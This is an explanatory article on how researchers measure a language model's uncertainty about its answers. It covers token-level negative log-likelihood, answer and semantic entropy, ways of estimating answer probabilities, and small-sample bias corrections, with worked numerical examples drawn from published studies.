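# Measuring a language model's uncertainty about its answers: entropy over answer categories and token-level negative log-likelihood

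## What does it mean for a language model to be uncertain about an answer?

Researchers measure a language model's uncertainty about an answer at two levels. At the macro level, they measure how the model's probability spreads over the answers it might give. At the micro level, they measure how improbable the individual pieces of text in a single response were. Both measures can help flag answers that may be wrong, or decide when to send a question from a small model to a larger one. For the same question, one measure can indicate high uncertainty while the other indicates low uncertainty. The macro measure usually takes far more computation.

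### How a model produces a response

A large language model writes text in units called tokens, which can be words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary of tokens is fixed and large. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) gives the size of the vocabulary that OpenAI uses as 199,997 tokens. At each step, the model takes the prompt and the text generated so far and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities sum to one and form the next-token distribution. The program running the model selects one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until it selects a special end marker. The response is the whole sequence of tokens generated for a prompt.

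Each step depends on the steps before it, so the probability of a response is a product of conditional probabilities. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$,

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\, p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}).$$

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. This product shrinks quickly as responses get longer. Even if every token of a 100-token response has probability 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 1 in 38,000.

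There are two common ways to select the token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt yields the same response each time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and repeated runs can then yield different responses. Many programs first discard the least probable tokens, and nearly all let the user set a temperature $T$. The program divides the model's raw score $z_j$ for each token by this number before it turns the scores into probabilities, a step that *ARES* (2025) writes out as a "temperature-scaled softmax":

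$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}.$$

If two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, they have probabilities 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. Herbold and Lemmerich remark that changing the temperature amounts to using a different language model, at least where uncertainty is concerned. An uncertainty figure is therefore incomplete without the temperature at which it was measured.

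### Surprisal and entropy

The surprisal of an outcome with probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$, measured in bits. When a fair coin lands heads, the surprisal is 1 bit. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the surprisal of heads is 0.15 bits and the surprisal of tails is 3.32 bits.

Shannon entropy is the average surprisal, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

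The fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the biased coin 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads 0 bits. With $N$ possible outcomes, the maximum entropy is $\log_2 N$, reached when all outcomes are equally likely, so the entropy over the answers to a four-option question is at most 2 bits.

Each outcome of a coin toss has its own surprisal, but the coin has a single entropy however it lands. If the biased coin lands tails, that toss has a surprisal of 3.32 bits, but the coin's entropy is still 0.47 bits. Much of the confusion about uncertainty in language models comes from mixing up surprisal and entropy.

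Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the usual name for surprisal in machine learning. Authors often compute it with the natural logarithm, which gives a value in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so the NLL of a whole response, the sequence NLL, is the sum of the NLLs of its tokens. For the three-token response above, it is 1 + 0.32 + 0.15, or 1.47 bits. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the mean NLL, here 0.49 bits.

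### One question at two levels

Herbold and Lemmerich use the example of asking a model for the capital of Scotland. It might respond "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh", "It is Edinburgh" or, through an unlucky draw, "Glasgow". Suppose these are the only possible responses, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Their sequence NLLs are then 1, 2 and 2 bits, and the entropy over whole responses is 1.5 bits.

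Someone who only wants to know the city does not care about the difference between the two Edinburgh sentences. An answer category is a set of responses that count as the same answer, and an answer mapping is the rule that assigns each response to its category. With one category per city, Edinburgh has probability 3/4 and Glasgow 1/4. The entropy of this distribution is 0.81 bits. That is the answer entropy, also called total response entropy. (When the mapping groups free-text responses by meaning, the usual name is semantic entropy.)

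"It is Edinburgh." and "Glasgow" have the same sequence NLL, 2 bits, although the model answers Edinburgh three times as often as Glasgow. About 1.6 of the 2 bits for "It is Edinburgh." come from the choice of that sentence over the longer one. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *U-Space* that the probability of a sequence depends on its length and wording, so it does not directly measure how reliable the answer is.

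The gap between NLL and answer entropy can be arbitrarily large. If a model named Edinburgh in 1,024 equally probable sentences, every response would have an NLL of 10 bits, but the answer entropy would be zero. The mean NLL per token can also be much lower than the answer entropy. Suppose each response has 20 tokens, of which 19 are practically certain and the other, the name of the city, is an even choice between two. The answer entropy is 1 bit, but the mean NLL is 0.05 bits, which looks like near-certainty because the uncertainty about the city is averaged over all 20 tokens.

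Token entropy also belongs to the micro level. It is the entropy of the next-token distribution at one position, and does not depend on which token the program then draws. At the first word of the Scotland example, the candidates are "The", "It" and "Glasgow" and the entropy is 1.5 bits, but part of that reflects only uncertainty about how to begin the sentence. *Intention Collapse* (2026) therefore warns against treating next-token entropy as uncertainty over a task's options, and notes that small changes at the end of a prompt can shift it. Adding up the token entropies along one response does not solve this problem because, as Herbold and Lemmerich point out, the sum covers only the path the model took and ignores what would have followed a different first word.

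Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, reports how the half-billion-parameter model Qwen 0.5B answered a multiple-choice question. The model generated "D" with a token entropy of 0.000 bits. Five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C, an answer entropy of 1.92 bits out of a possible 2.32. Mudgal concludes that the model was confident about each token but unsure of the answer. However, the two figures are hard to reconcile. If each token of such a short response really had a probability above 0.999, as Mudgal reports for these models, five draws from the same distribution would almost always agree. Probably either the entropy and the samples came from different settings or one of the measurements was faulty, so the case illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it.

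### Spread, confidence and correctness

Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) distinguish uncertainty from confidence in *Generating with Confidence*. They define uncertainty as the dispersion of the model's possible predictions for a fixed input, so it depends only on the question, while confidence also depends on the particular response. In the Scotland example, the answer entropy is 0.81 bits whichever response the model gives, but its confidence is 3/4 in Edinburgh and 1/4 in Glasgow. Someone who receives the response "Glasgow" would want to know that the model's confidence in it is only 1/4.

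*A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) observes that much of the field treats uncertainty and lack of confidence as interchangeable, and mostly does the same for simplicity. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) explain the difference carefully in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, but then set it aside because nobody can list all possible responses.

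Correctness is separate from uncertainty because it depends on the world, and both measures reflect only what the model absorbed about the world in training. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Under the Curve*, ran a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model 64 times on each of a set of hard science questions. On 60 of the questions, the answer entropy was below 0.5 bits, so the model nearly always gave the same answer. On four of those 60, it was wrong every time. Mudgal found a more extreme case in Gemma3-1B, a small Google model, which gave consistent but incorrect answers across whole test sets, so its answer entropy stayed near zero despite the errors. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) notes that a model can repeat one wrong answer in every sample and still assign a low probability to the tokens it produces. Token-level negative log-likelihood could then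 flag an error that answer entropy misses, but how often this happens is an empirical question.

A wide spread of answers does not necessarily mean the model is wrong, either. Lin and colleagues mention the question of when the Philadelphia Eagles had last won the Super Bowl, as of 2023. The game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season, so both 2017 and 2018 are defensible answers. A model that splits evenly between them has an answer entropy of 1 bit without making a mistake.

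### How researchers score a measure

Researchers usually measure how well an uncertainty measure separates right answers from wrong ones by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the measure ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 means chance performance and 1 means perfect separation.

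Researchers use correlation to compare two measures. Pearson's coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely the paired values follow a straight line. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, correlate several token-level measures with answer entropy, question by question. A high correlation means that the two measures rise and fall together, but it doesn't show whether either is closely related to correctness.

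Calibration is how closely a model's stated or implied probabilities match how often its answers are correct. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are right. Calibration is independent of ranking, so halving every confidence score would leave the AUROC unchanged but could make calibration much worse. For this reason, Lin and colleagues treat overconfidence as a problem to solve after finding a measure that ranks answers well.

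### The same words for different quantities

The literature has no settled vocabulary, and "predictive entropy" is the least consistent term. Lin and colleagues use it for the entropy over all possible responses, as does *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026). Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, use it for $-\log p(s \mid x)$, the sequence NLL of a single response $s$, and *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) gives the same formula. Chen and colleagues apply it to the tokens of the question, before the model has generated anything. Braun and colleagues use it to mean token entropy, which they average over the text that the model generates before its final answer. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) also has a "first-token predictive entropy".

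Sequence NLL and the entropy over responses came to share a name because entropy is average surprisal. If one samples many responses and averages their sequence NLLs, the result estimates the entropy over responses. *LProp* (2026) describes predictive entropy as this average, and Duan and colleagues say that in practice people usually take the mean over several responses. A single response gives only the surprisal of one outcome, like the 3.32 bits of the coin that landed tails.

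The macro measure has the opposite problem, with five names for one idea. One is "total response entropy", and Zhu and colleagues use "answer entropy". In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), Scherrer, Shi and colleagues had models choose between two actions in moral dilemmas. They use "action entropy" and stress that it concerns confidence in the choice rather than in the tokens. *HARDEN* (2026) uses "discrete semantic entropy" for the frequencies of three fixed labels, and *Intention Collapse* suggests "option-normalized entropy" for the letters of a multiple-choice question. These works form the categories and estimate their probabilities differently, but the entropy formula is the same.

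Papers also scale entropy differently. *HARDEN* divides it by the logarithm of the number of labels, and *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* divides it by the logarithm of the number of samples, so that the result lies between 0 and 1. On the second scale, Mudgal's 1.92 bits become 0.83. It is safest to check whether a paper's "entropy" formula sums over answers, the vocabulary at one position, or the tokens of one response.

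### Why the relation between the levels matters

Answer entropy usually requires many responses to the same question, and often a second model to sort them into categories, while token-level measures require only one response. Chen and colleagues timed one measure of each kind on grade-school mathematics problems with a 14-billion-parameter model. Perplexity, which is the exponential of the mean NLL, took 9.8 seconds per problem, and semantic entropy took 151.8 seconds.

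Computing the token-level negative log-likelihood requires token probabilities, which not every provider discloses. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) names OpenAI and DeepSeek among those that do, through their APIs, but only for the sequence the model generated and not for all the sequences it could have generated. Where the probabilities are available, the token-level number takes much less computation than estimating the distribution over answers, which raises the question of when it is justified to use one in place of the other.

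## How is the entropy over a fixed set of answers computed?

Once the probability of each answer category is known, Shannon's formula gives the answer entropy. If a model chooses among the four options of a multiple-choice question with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, the terms of the sum are 0.50, 0.52, 0.41 and 0.22 bits, and the answer entropy is 1.65 bits. Dividing by the maximum for four options, 2 bits, gives 0.82, which is easier to compare across questions with different numbers of options.

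Most of the difficulty is in finding the probability of each answer. Researchers use the probabilities the model gives the option labels at the first token of the answer, score the full text of every option, or sample many responses and count how often each answer appears. These methods need different kinds of access to the model, and they can give different entropies for the same model and question.

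### Reading the option labels

The prompt lists the options with labels such as A to D and asks for a letter. The program runs the model up to the point where the answer should begin and reads the next-token probabilities of the four letters. This method needs the least computation. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026), which describes a model built to make such choices, reports that it takes one forward pass (a single run of the network over the text), while writing an answer of $T$ tokens takes $T$ passes in sequence. The method works only if each label is a single token and the response begins with that label. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the counterexample "A possible answer could be C", which begins with "A" although the answer is C.

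Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the probability of every token. Commercial services show less. For GPT-4o, OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, but according to *MORABLES* (2025), these consistently included the answer labels.

The same label can correspond to several tokens, because "True", "true" and "True" with a leading space are separate entries in the vocabulary. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) therefore adds up the probabilities of five such forms for each label. Reading only the wrong form gives a distribution over tokens that the model would seldom use. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares scoring the answer letter alone with scoring the space and the letter together as one token. Including the space raised every model's accuracy, changed which model came first, and improved calibration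 for most models, in one case by a factor of four.

The next decision is which tokens to include in the entropy. With $p_v$ for the probability of token $v$ and $S$ for the chosen set of tokens, the general form is

$$H_S = -\sum_{v \in S} q_v \log_2 q_v, \qquad q_v = \frac{p_v}{\sum_{u \in S} p_u}.$$

The set can be the whole vocabulary, the $k$ most probable tokens, or the option labels alone. Suppose A, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.40, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.04, and 20 other tokens, such as "The" and "I", share the remaining 0.20 equally. The same distribution then has these entropies:

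| Tokens included | Treatment of the 20 other tokens | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Option labels only | All dropped | 1.65 |
| Option labels and "other" | Merged into one category | 2.04 |
| Ten most probable tokens | Six kept, 14 dropped | 2.08 |
| Whole vocabulary | All kept separate | 2.90 |

The first two rows are answer entropies. The last two are versions of token entropy, since "The" and "I" are not answers. *Don't Blink* (2026) uses the top-$k$ version with $k = 20$. *Certain but not Probable?* also starts from the tokens the provider returns but adds an "other" token for the missing probability. It notes that the result is probably slightly below the true token entropy. Merging many improbable tokens into one hides the differences among them.

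An option can also be missing from the 20 most probable tokens that a provider returns. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) divides the leftover probability equally among the missing options, but caps each one's share at the probability of the least probable option that appeared. This cap can be too high, because a missing option cannot be more probable than the twentieth token, which may be less probable than every option that appeared.

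### Scoring the full text of each option

A second method scores the text of each option instead of a label. The program appends the text to the question and adds up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens. This sum is the negative of the option's sequence NLL. *JET* (2026) computes each token's probability over the full vocabulary, without sampling or changing the temperature, so the score is exact for that wording. Scoring takes about one forward pass per option. It also requires probabilities for text the model did not generate, so it doesn't work with services that disclose probabilities only for generated text.

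Every extra token lowers the score, so short options have an advantage. In one task in *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), the option "moves" is one token and "stays still" is three. The usual remedies are to divide the score by the option's length in tokens, characters or bytes, or to subtract the option's log-probability under a neutral prompt such as "Answer:". *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes the subtraction as pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much the question raises the option's probability.

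Each remedy has its own bias. *Consistency Without Alignment* rejects the per-token mean because it replaces a bias toward short options with a bias toward predictable ones. Character counts can also affect scores. *OLMES* (2024), a standard for evaluating language models, reports that some models did slightly better on a set of yes-or-no questions because "yes" has one more character than "no". PMI requires extra computation and depends on the neutral prompt. An early neutral prompt in *Consistency Without Alignment* wrongly omitted the list of options, even though the model's prior preference for an option changed with the number of options listed.

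These methods were designed for picking the best option, so a distorted scale does little harm as long as the right option comes first. Entropy, however, depends on the relative sizes of all the scores. Suppose "moves" has a probability of 0.10 after the question and "stays still" has 0.05. Rescaled to sum to one, they give a 67/33 split and an entropy of 0.92 bits. With per-token means, the split becomes 21/79 and the entropy 0.75 bits. If their probabilities under the neutral prompt are 0.05 and 0.005, PMI gives 17/83 and 0.65 bits. Both corrections make "stays still" the more probable option, and only the first entropy uses the model's uncorrected probabilities for the two texts. A paper that reports entropy from normalised option scores should therefore name the normalisation.

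An option's score also covers only one wording, while the model may put most of its probability on other ways to say the same thing. No length correction solves this problem. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) named the effect and proposed a form of PMI to compensate for it. The effect also depends on the question's format. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) distinguishes a cloze format, which doesn't show the model the alternatives, from a hybrid format, which lists them without labels. A model that has been shown the list should be more likely to use its exact words.

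Scoring the text of each option suits base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions and may not answer with a letter when asked. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of common sense in more than 100 languages, uses this method for base models and has instruction-tuned models write out their answers.

### Sampling responses and counting

The third route uses only the text of the responses. A researcher generates $n$ complete responses to the same question, assigns each to an answer category, and uses each category's share of the responses as its probability. Scherrer and colleagues chose this route because listing every possible response is infeasible and because several of the companies whose models they surveyed did not disclose token probabilities. For each ambiguous moral question, they sampled ten responses to each of six versions, or 60 in total.

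Entropy estimated from sampled answers depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose a model answers with a single letter, and at temperature 1 the four options have shares of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. The entropy is then 1.65 bits at temperature 1, 1.43 bits at 0.7 and 1.17 bits at 0.5. Researchers have used all three temperatures.

In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers per question and further analyzed only the questions whose answers had an entropy above 0.89. In one of their examples, a model answered a question about a flashlight with B five times and D five times, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. If the threshold is in bits, as this example suggests, it excludes a 7–3 split (0.88 bits) but keeps an 8–1–1 split (0.92 bits), even though the leading answer is more common in the 8–1–1 split, because entropy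 rises with the number of alternatives as well as with their combined share.

van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, used the same kind of estimate, which he calls response entropy, to test whether a model becomes less certain when it has less information. The questions came from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which a passage contains each answer. He gave GPT-4o mini the whole passage, only the first part of it, or none, and collected ten responses of one to three words at temperature 0.7 for each of 400 questions. Responses counted as the same answer if their text matched after light clean-up. From the entropy $H_0$ without the passage and the entropy $H(C)$ with context $C$, he defined a resolution ratio,

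$$\rho_R(C) = \frac{\max(0,\, H_0 - H(C))}{H_0},$$

which is the fraction of the original uncertainty that the context removes. He set it to zero when $H_0 = 0$.

One question asked for the theme of Super Bowl 50. Without the passage, the five responses van Buuren lists included "Legacy Game" and "Broncos vs. Panthers", with an entropy of 1.92 bits. With the passage, every response was "Golden anniversary", so the entropy was zero and the ratio was 1. Across the full sample, the complete passage removed about 81% of the uncertainty. As he shortened the passage, entropy rose steadily and accuracy fell. With half the passage, entropy explained 24% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 19% for the share of the most common answer.

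The ratio misses cases in which the model starts out confidently wrong. When asked what AFC stands for without the passage, the model kept answering Asian Football Confederation, and with the passage it always gave the correct answer, American Football Conference. The passage corrected every response, but the ratio is zero because the original answers had no spread to remove. This pattern appeared in 41 of the 400 questions. The example also shows that the entropy depends on how answers are matched. One of the listed responses reads "Asian Football Conference", which a strict comparison would count separately, yet van Buuren reports an entropy of zero.

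### Refusals, hedges and unreadable replies

Some responses choose none of the options. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) reproduces replies to trolley problems, in which someone must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley to save lives. Several replies say there is no one right answer. Another adds "a common argument in favor of diverting the trolley" without endorsing it, and the coders marked that reply borderline.

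One can drop such replies or give them a category of their own. If $r$ is their share and $H_{\text{valid}}$ the entropy among the remaining answers, a separate category gives

$$H = h(r) + (1 - r)\,H_{\text{valid}},$$

where $h(r)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $r$. Take valid answers that split 50/30/15/5. Dropping the other replies leaves 1.65 bits whatever their share. If they make up 20% of responses, a separate category raises the entropy to 2.04 bits. Dividing that 20% further into 10% refusals, 6% hedges and 4% unreadable replies raises it to 2.34 bits. But if the model refuses 90% of the time, the separate category lowers the entropy to 0.63 bits, because the model's behaviour has become predictable. The maximum changes as well, from 2 bits with four categories to 2.32 with five.

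*Express Your Doubts* (2025) counts an invalid response as a possible outcome, so the outcomes of a coin toss are heads, tails and invalid. Scherrer and colleagues excluded invalid answers and told the models not to say that they could not answer moral questions. If a model gave no valid answer to one version of a question, they assigned a probability of 0.5 to each of the two actions. A model that always refuses therefore gets the maximum entropy of 1 bit for that version, but it would get zero if invalid answers were a separate category.

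Whether a refusal counts as uncertainty depends on the purpose. A refusal is missing data in a study of which action a model favours, but it is one of the outcomes if the aim is to predict what a user will see. Reporting both $r$ and $H_{\text{valid}}$ is most informative, since a reader can compute the combined figure from them.

### Pooling over question wordings

A model's answer can change when the wording of a question or the order of its options changes. To measure the model's uncertainty about the question rather than about one prompt, researchers average the answer distributions over several versions of the question and take the entropy of the average. Scherrer and colleagues used three question templates and two option orders, and gave all six versions equal weight. They stress that the analyst has to choose the weights, since nobody knows how users would phrase the question.

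The pooled entropy has two parts. With $A$ for the answer and $W$ for the wording,

$$H(A) = \underbrace{\sum_w p(w)\,H(A \mid W = w)}_{\text{within wordings}} + \underbrace{I(A; W)}_{\text{between wordings}}.$$

The first part is the mean entropy within the wordings. The second is the mutual information between wording and answer, which measures how much one learns about the answer from knowing which wording the model received. Mutual information is zero if all wordings lead to the same answer distribution and positive otherwise, so the pooled entropy is never below the mean entropy within wordings.

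Suppose a model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time under one wording and 10% under another. The entropy of its answers is 0.47 bits under each wording. Pooling the answers gives a 50/50 distribution with an entropy of 1 bit, so the difference in wording accounts for the other 0.53 bits. A second model that splits 50/50 under both wordings also has a pooled entropy of 1 bit, but none of it comes from the difference in wording. Pooled entropy alone therefore doesn't distinguish a model whose answer depends mostly on the wording from one that is evenly split under both.

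The effect of paraphrasing a question on answer entropy varies greatly. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports answer entropy over 200 responses to open survey questions, first with one fixed prompt and then with ten paraphrases. When the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was asked about the most important problem, paraphrasing raised entropy from 1.26 to 2.92 nats, while changing spaces and punctuation raised it only to 1.36. For Llama-3.1-8B on the same question, paraphrasing lowered entropy slightly, from 4.81 to 4.61 nats. The inequality allows this because it concerns the average over the pooled wordings, and a single fixed prompt can have a higher entropy than that average. In general, paraphrasing added most where the fixed prompt produced the least variety.

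In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide a fixed number of samples among different wordings of a question. They sampled 12 responses from GPT-3.5 for each of 1,000 trivia questions. Semantic entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.801 when all 12 responses came from one wording, and 0.831 when three came from each of four wordings. On a second set of questions, the gain was smaller, from 0.611 to 0.624.

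The meaning of the between part depends on what one varies. Cox and colleagues vary the paraphrase and treat the between part as a shortcoming of the model, since rewording a question should not change the answer. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) varies how an ambiguous question is clarified. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that differences between interpretations reflect ambiguity in the question, whereas the same term reflects a lack of knowledge in the older version of the formula, which compares several models. *Dropouts in Confidence* (2025) applies the decomposition to moral dilemmas by randomly switching off parts of the network. The equation holds in all these cases but does not identify the source of the uncertainty.

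### Why small samples underestimate entropy

Entropy calculated from observed shares is too low on average. With four equally likely answers, the true entropy is 2 bits. Five samples cannot divide evenly among four answers, so even the most varied outcome, 2–1–1–1, gives only 1.92 bits. The average over all possible samples is 1.46 bits, because less varied outcomes are common. Entropy is underestimated for the same mathematical reason that pooled entropy exceeds the mean within wordings. Each small sample has a distorted distribution. Averaging these distributions cancels the distortions, but the average of their entropies remains below the true entropy. A sample of $n$ responses also cannot give more than $\log_2 n$ bits, which is 3.32 for ten responses.

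This bias also affects comparisons. In van Buuren's experiment, ten samples capture the wide spread of answers without the passage less well than the narrow spread with it, so the resolution ratio is probably somewhat too low. Splitting samples among wordings causes a different error. Suppose a model answers 50/50 under each of two wordings, and we draw two responses for each. The estimated entropy averages 0.5 bits within wordings and 0.78 bits after pooling, so the wording appears to account for 0.28 bits when it has no effect. Cox and colleagues, who measure variance rather than entropy, allow for this by comparing the between-wording share with a baseline of one divided by the number of responses per wording. With two responses for each of six wordings, Llama 2-Chat's share on the trivia questions was 53.5%, barely above the 50% baseline. With six responses for each of two wordings, the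 share was 38.0% against a baseline of 16.7%, which is much better evidence that wording matters.

The simplest correction, known as Miller–Madow, adds the leading term of the bias:

$$H_{\text{corrected}} = H_{\text{observed}} + \frac{K - 1}{2n \ln 2} \text{ bits},$$

where $K$ is the number of possible answers. For four answers and five samples it adds 0.43 bits and raises the average from 1.46 to 1.90. It works less well when $K$ is unknown. Using the number of different answers in the sample, about three on average here, raises the estimate only to 1.76 bits.

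### Estimating the answers that have not appeared

For open questions, we need to estimate how many answer categories the sample missed. Ecologists face the same problem when they use a limited number of sightings to estimate how many species live in an area. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) adapted the ecologists' methods to language models in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*.

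If many categories appeared exactly once, the sample probably missed others. The Good–Turing method estimates the coverage, which is the total probability of the categories seen, as $1 - f_1/n$, where $f_1$ is the number of categories that appeared exactly once and $n$ is the number of responses. Suppose ten responses fall into five categories with counts of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1. The estimated coverage is then 0.7, and dividing the five observed categories by 0.7 gives an estimate of about seven in total. This assumes that the unseen categories are about as probable as the seen ones. If they are rarer, the true number is higher.

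The Chao–Shen estimator applies this to entropy. It multiplies each observed share by the coverage, then divides each term of the entropy sum by the probability that a category of that size would appear in the sample at least once. This gives rare categories extra weight to compensate for similar ones that the sample missed. In the example, the estimate rises from 1.96 to 2.61 bits.

The Good–Turing count fails when all responses differ, because the estimated coverage is then zero. For this case, McCabe and colleagues use a count by Lin and colleagues, which is based on a second model's scores for how closely each pair of responses agrees in meaning. When some responses match, their hybrid uses the larger of the two counts. It then adjusts the entropy in the same way as Chao–Shen.

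They tested the estimators on five instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Since the true entropy is unknown, they used an estimate from 100 responses as the reference and measured how far estimates from ten responses fell from it. The hybrid had the lowest mean squared error in every combination of model and dataset:

| Model and questions | Observed shares | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
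|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 2.04 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 12B, multi-step questions (HotpotQA) | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The biggest gains came on the biomedical questions, which can have up to 15 reference answers. There was little to gain where the observed shares already gave a small error. On average, the hybrid slightly overestimated the entropy for Gemma 3, which McCabe and colleagues attribute to three unusual questions. The reference entropy is itself an estimate from 100 responses, which may miss some answers when many are rare, so the true errors could be larger. Using token probabilities to weight each sampled response underestimated the entropy about as much as counting responses did.

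### Combining counts with token probabilities

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) describes another way token probabilities can help. The method starts with a range of possible answer distributions and updates it as responses arrive. The basic version represents uncertainty about the category probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard choice for a set of proportions, and each new response adds one to its category's count. The entropy estimate is the average entropy over the distributions that remain plausible.

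Suppose a model gives the same answer five times to a question with four options. The entropy calculated from the observed shares is zero. If all distributions over the four options are initially considered equally plausible, the Bayesian estimate is 1.24 bits, because the model might still give other answers if asked again. With only five responses, the estimate depends heavily on this starting assumption.

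The token probabilities narrow the range. A category's probability is at least the sum of the probabilities of the distinct responses seen in it. If those five responses used wordings with a combined probability of 0.95, the remaining three options share at most 0.05, and the entropy cannot exceed 0.37 bits. Ciosek and colleagues call this constraint key to their good results. It also makes the estimator useful with a single response, since a response with a probability near one implies an entropy near zero. For open questions, they use a separate set of prompts to learn how many categories to expect. The method can also draw more responses for questions whose entropy is still poorly known.

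They compared it with earlier estimators on three models with 3 to 24 billion parameters and four sets of questions, using 800 test prompts from each set. It needed 41% fewer samples on average to reach the same AUROC for detecting hallucinations. The advantage was largest with very few samples. For Llama 2 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, two samples gave an AUROC of 0.723, compared with 0.652 from counting. With five samples, the figures were 0.752 and 0.730. The 41% applies to detecting wrong answers, not to the accuracy of the entropy estimates, which would have to be checked against a reference such as the 100-response estimate that McCabe and colleagues used. The method also needs the probabilities of the sampled responses, so it can't be used with models that return only text.

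## How are free-text responses sorted into answer categories?

An open question has no list of options, so the answer mapping has to put different wordings of the same answer in the same category. For responses of one to three words, it is often enough to compare the text after light clean-up, as van Buuren did. With full sentences, nearly every response is a different string, so the mapping has to compare meanings.

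### Semantic entropy step by step

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty*. In their example, a model gives the capital of France as "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over these three texts is 1.36 bits. Treating the two Paris texts as one answer gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits.

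The method is to sample several responses, group those with the same meaning, and compute the entropy over the groups. The grouping relies on entailment. One text entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. Natural language inference (NLI) models classify an ordered pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Kuhn and colleagues treat two responses as equivalent only if each entails the other. They put the question before each response because "Paris" on its own is not a statement and so entails nothing.

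The first response starts a group. The program compares each later response with the first member of every existing group, adds it to a group if the two responses entail each other, and otherwise starts a new group. Sorting ten responses takes 9 comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ.

This shortcut assumes that if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. However, an NLI model sometimes matches A with B and B with C but not A with C, and the groups then depend on the order of the responses. If A comes first, B joins it and C starts a new group, so the entropy is 0.92 bits. If B comes first, all three end up together and the entropy is zero. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge the problem but did not find it noticeable in practice. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for questions about images, removes the dependence on order by grouping all responses that are connected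 by a chain of equivalent pairs, but one wrong link can then join two large groups.

Kuhn and colleagues checked the NLI model against 300 hand-labelled cases from each of two datasets. It was right in 92.7% of cases on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and in about 95% on CoQA, which asks questions about a passage. Even at this level of accuracy, ten responses with the same meaning would have about an even chance of ending up in more than one group, if errors were independent and as common among equivalent pairs as overall. At a sampling temperature of 1.5, many responses were nonsensical strings of words from the passage, and accuracy fell to 61%.

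In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) applied the method to sentence-length responses. They used GPT-3.5 to judge whether one response entailed another, because it agreed well with human raters. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with a mean AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping the responses.

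Paragraphs are harder to group because two paragraphs rarely agree on every claim. Farquhar and colleagues therefore extracted 150 claims from 21 biographies written by GPT-4. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 generated new short answers to them. The researchers then computed the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim.

### Summing probabilities or counting responses

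Once the groups exist, there are two ways to estimate their probabilities. One adds up the probabilities of the responses in each group and rescales the totals to sum to one. The other, discrete semantic entropy, uses each group's share of the $n$ responses and needs no token probabilities:

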